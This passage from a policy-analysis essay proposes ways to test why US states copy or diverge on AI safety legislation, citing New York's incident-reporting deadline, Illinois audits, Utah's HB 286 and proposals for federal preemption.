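New York's shorter deadline for incident reports applies from 1 January 2027. The state's oversight office must publish a yearly report recommending changes to the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). If California shortens its own deadline before the first yearly report appears, it can't be learning from New York's published results, so emulation or a wish to match becomes more likely. If early reports prove valuable and California still doesn't shorten its deadline for several years, that would count against learning. No change would be weak evidence about coordination, since the two deadlines are compatible.

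Gounardes' minimum standards would be a better test of the coordination explanation, since a framework written for California might not satisfy them. Hochul has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic*). If New York adopts its own standards, keeps them and loses nothing, the coordination explanation should lose most of its remaining support. It would gain support if legislators reject the standards and say they would accept them if California did too.

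The effect of sunk costs will take longer to test. If they matter, New York would be likely to amend its law less readily as its new office builds up systems and trained staff, even if other states are changing theirs. Frequent, substantial amendments in the early 2030s would be evidence against this explanation.

Illinois' first audits are not due until 2028, so if several states copy the requirement in 2027, that would favour emulation over learning. If the first audits then reveal serious failings in developers' compliance, states that share Illinois' concerns should adopt audits if they learn from one another. If none has by 2030, learning looks weak. If trading up is at work, audited developers should support the same requirement elsewhere, because they could reuse their Illinois report at little extra cost and would gain if rivals without one had to pay for an audit too. If they lobby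 against it, that counts against trading up. Their support would be less conclusive, because Anthropic backed stricter rules in Massachusetts before any audit took place.

Utah's HB 286 could test whether coercion affects which states adopt the template. The bill had the template's computing and revenue thresholds, a public safety plan and 15-day incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote. Keith reports that Fiefia had withdrawn the bill and will bring it back in the coming session. If coercion is the mechanism, the bill should fail while the White House objects and pass once the pressure ends.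 If it passes despite the objection, federal pressure was not enough to keep states from adopting the template. If it fails even after the White House drops its objection, the pressure probably wasn't what stopped it.

Federal preemption could destroy the evidence or improve it, depending on its form. In June 2026, a House draft from Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would then not be free to differ on those subjects, so similarities between their laws would not be evidence for or against lock-in. A temporary ban would provide evidence once it expired. Network effects, sunk costs or simple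 approval could explain a return to the old template, but if states went separate ways, network effects and sunk costs would look like weak explanations.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's reworked version, which she outlined on 19 November, would set a floor that stricter state laws could exceed. The July incidents may have changed her mind, but the midterm elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, may have done so instead. Under a floor, Illinois could keep its audit while most states relied on a weaker federal law. If Illinois dropped the audit to match them, despite good results and no federal pressure, that would be strong evidence for the coordination explanation. If Illinois kept the audit for years without being disadvantaged, that explanation would be hard to defend. This test may not be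 possible for some time, since none of the three speakers at the December panel in Washington expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.
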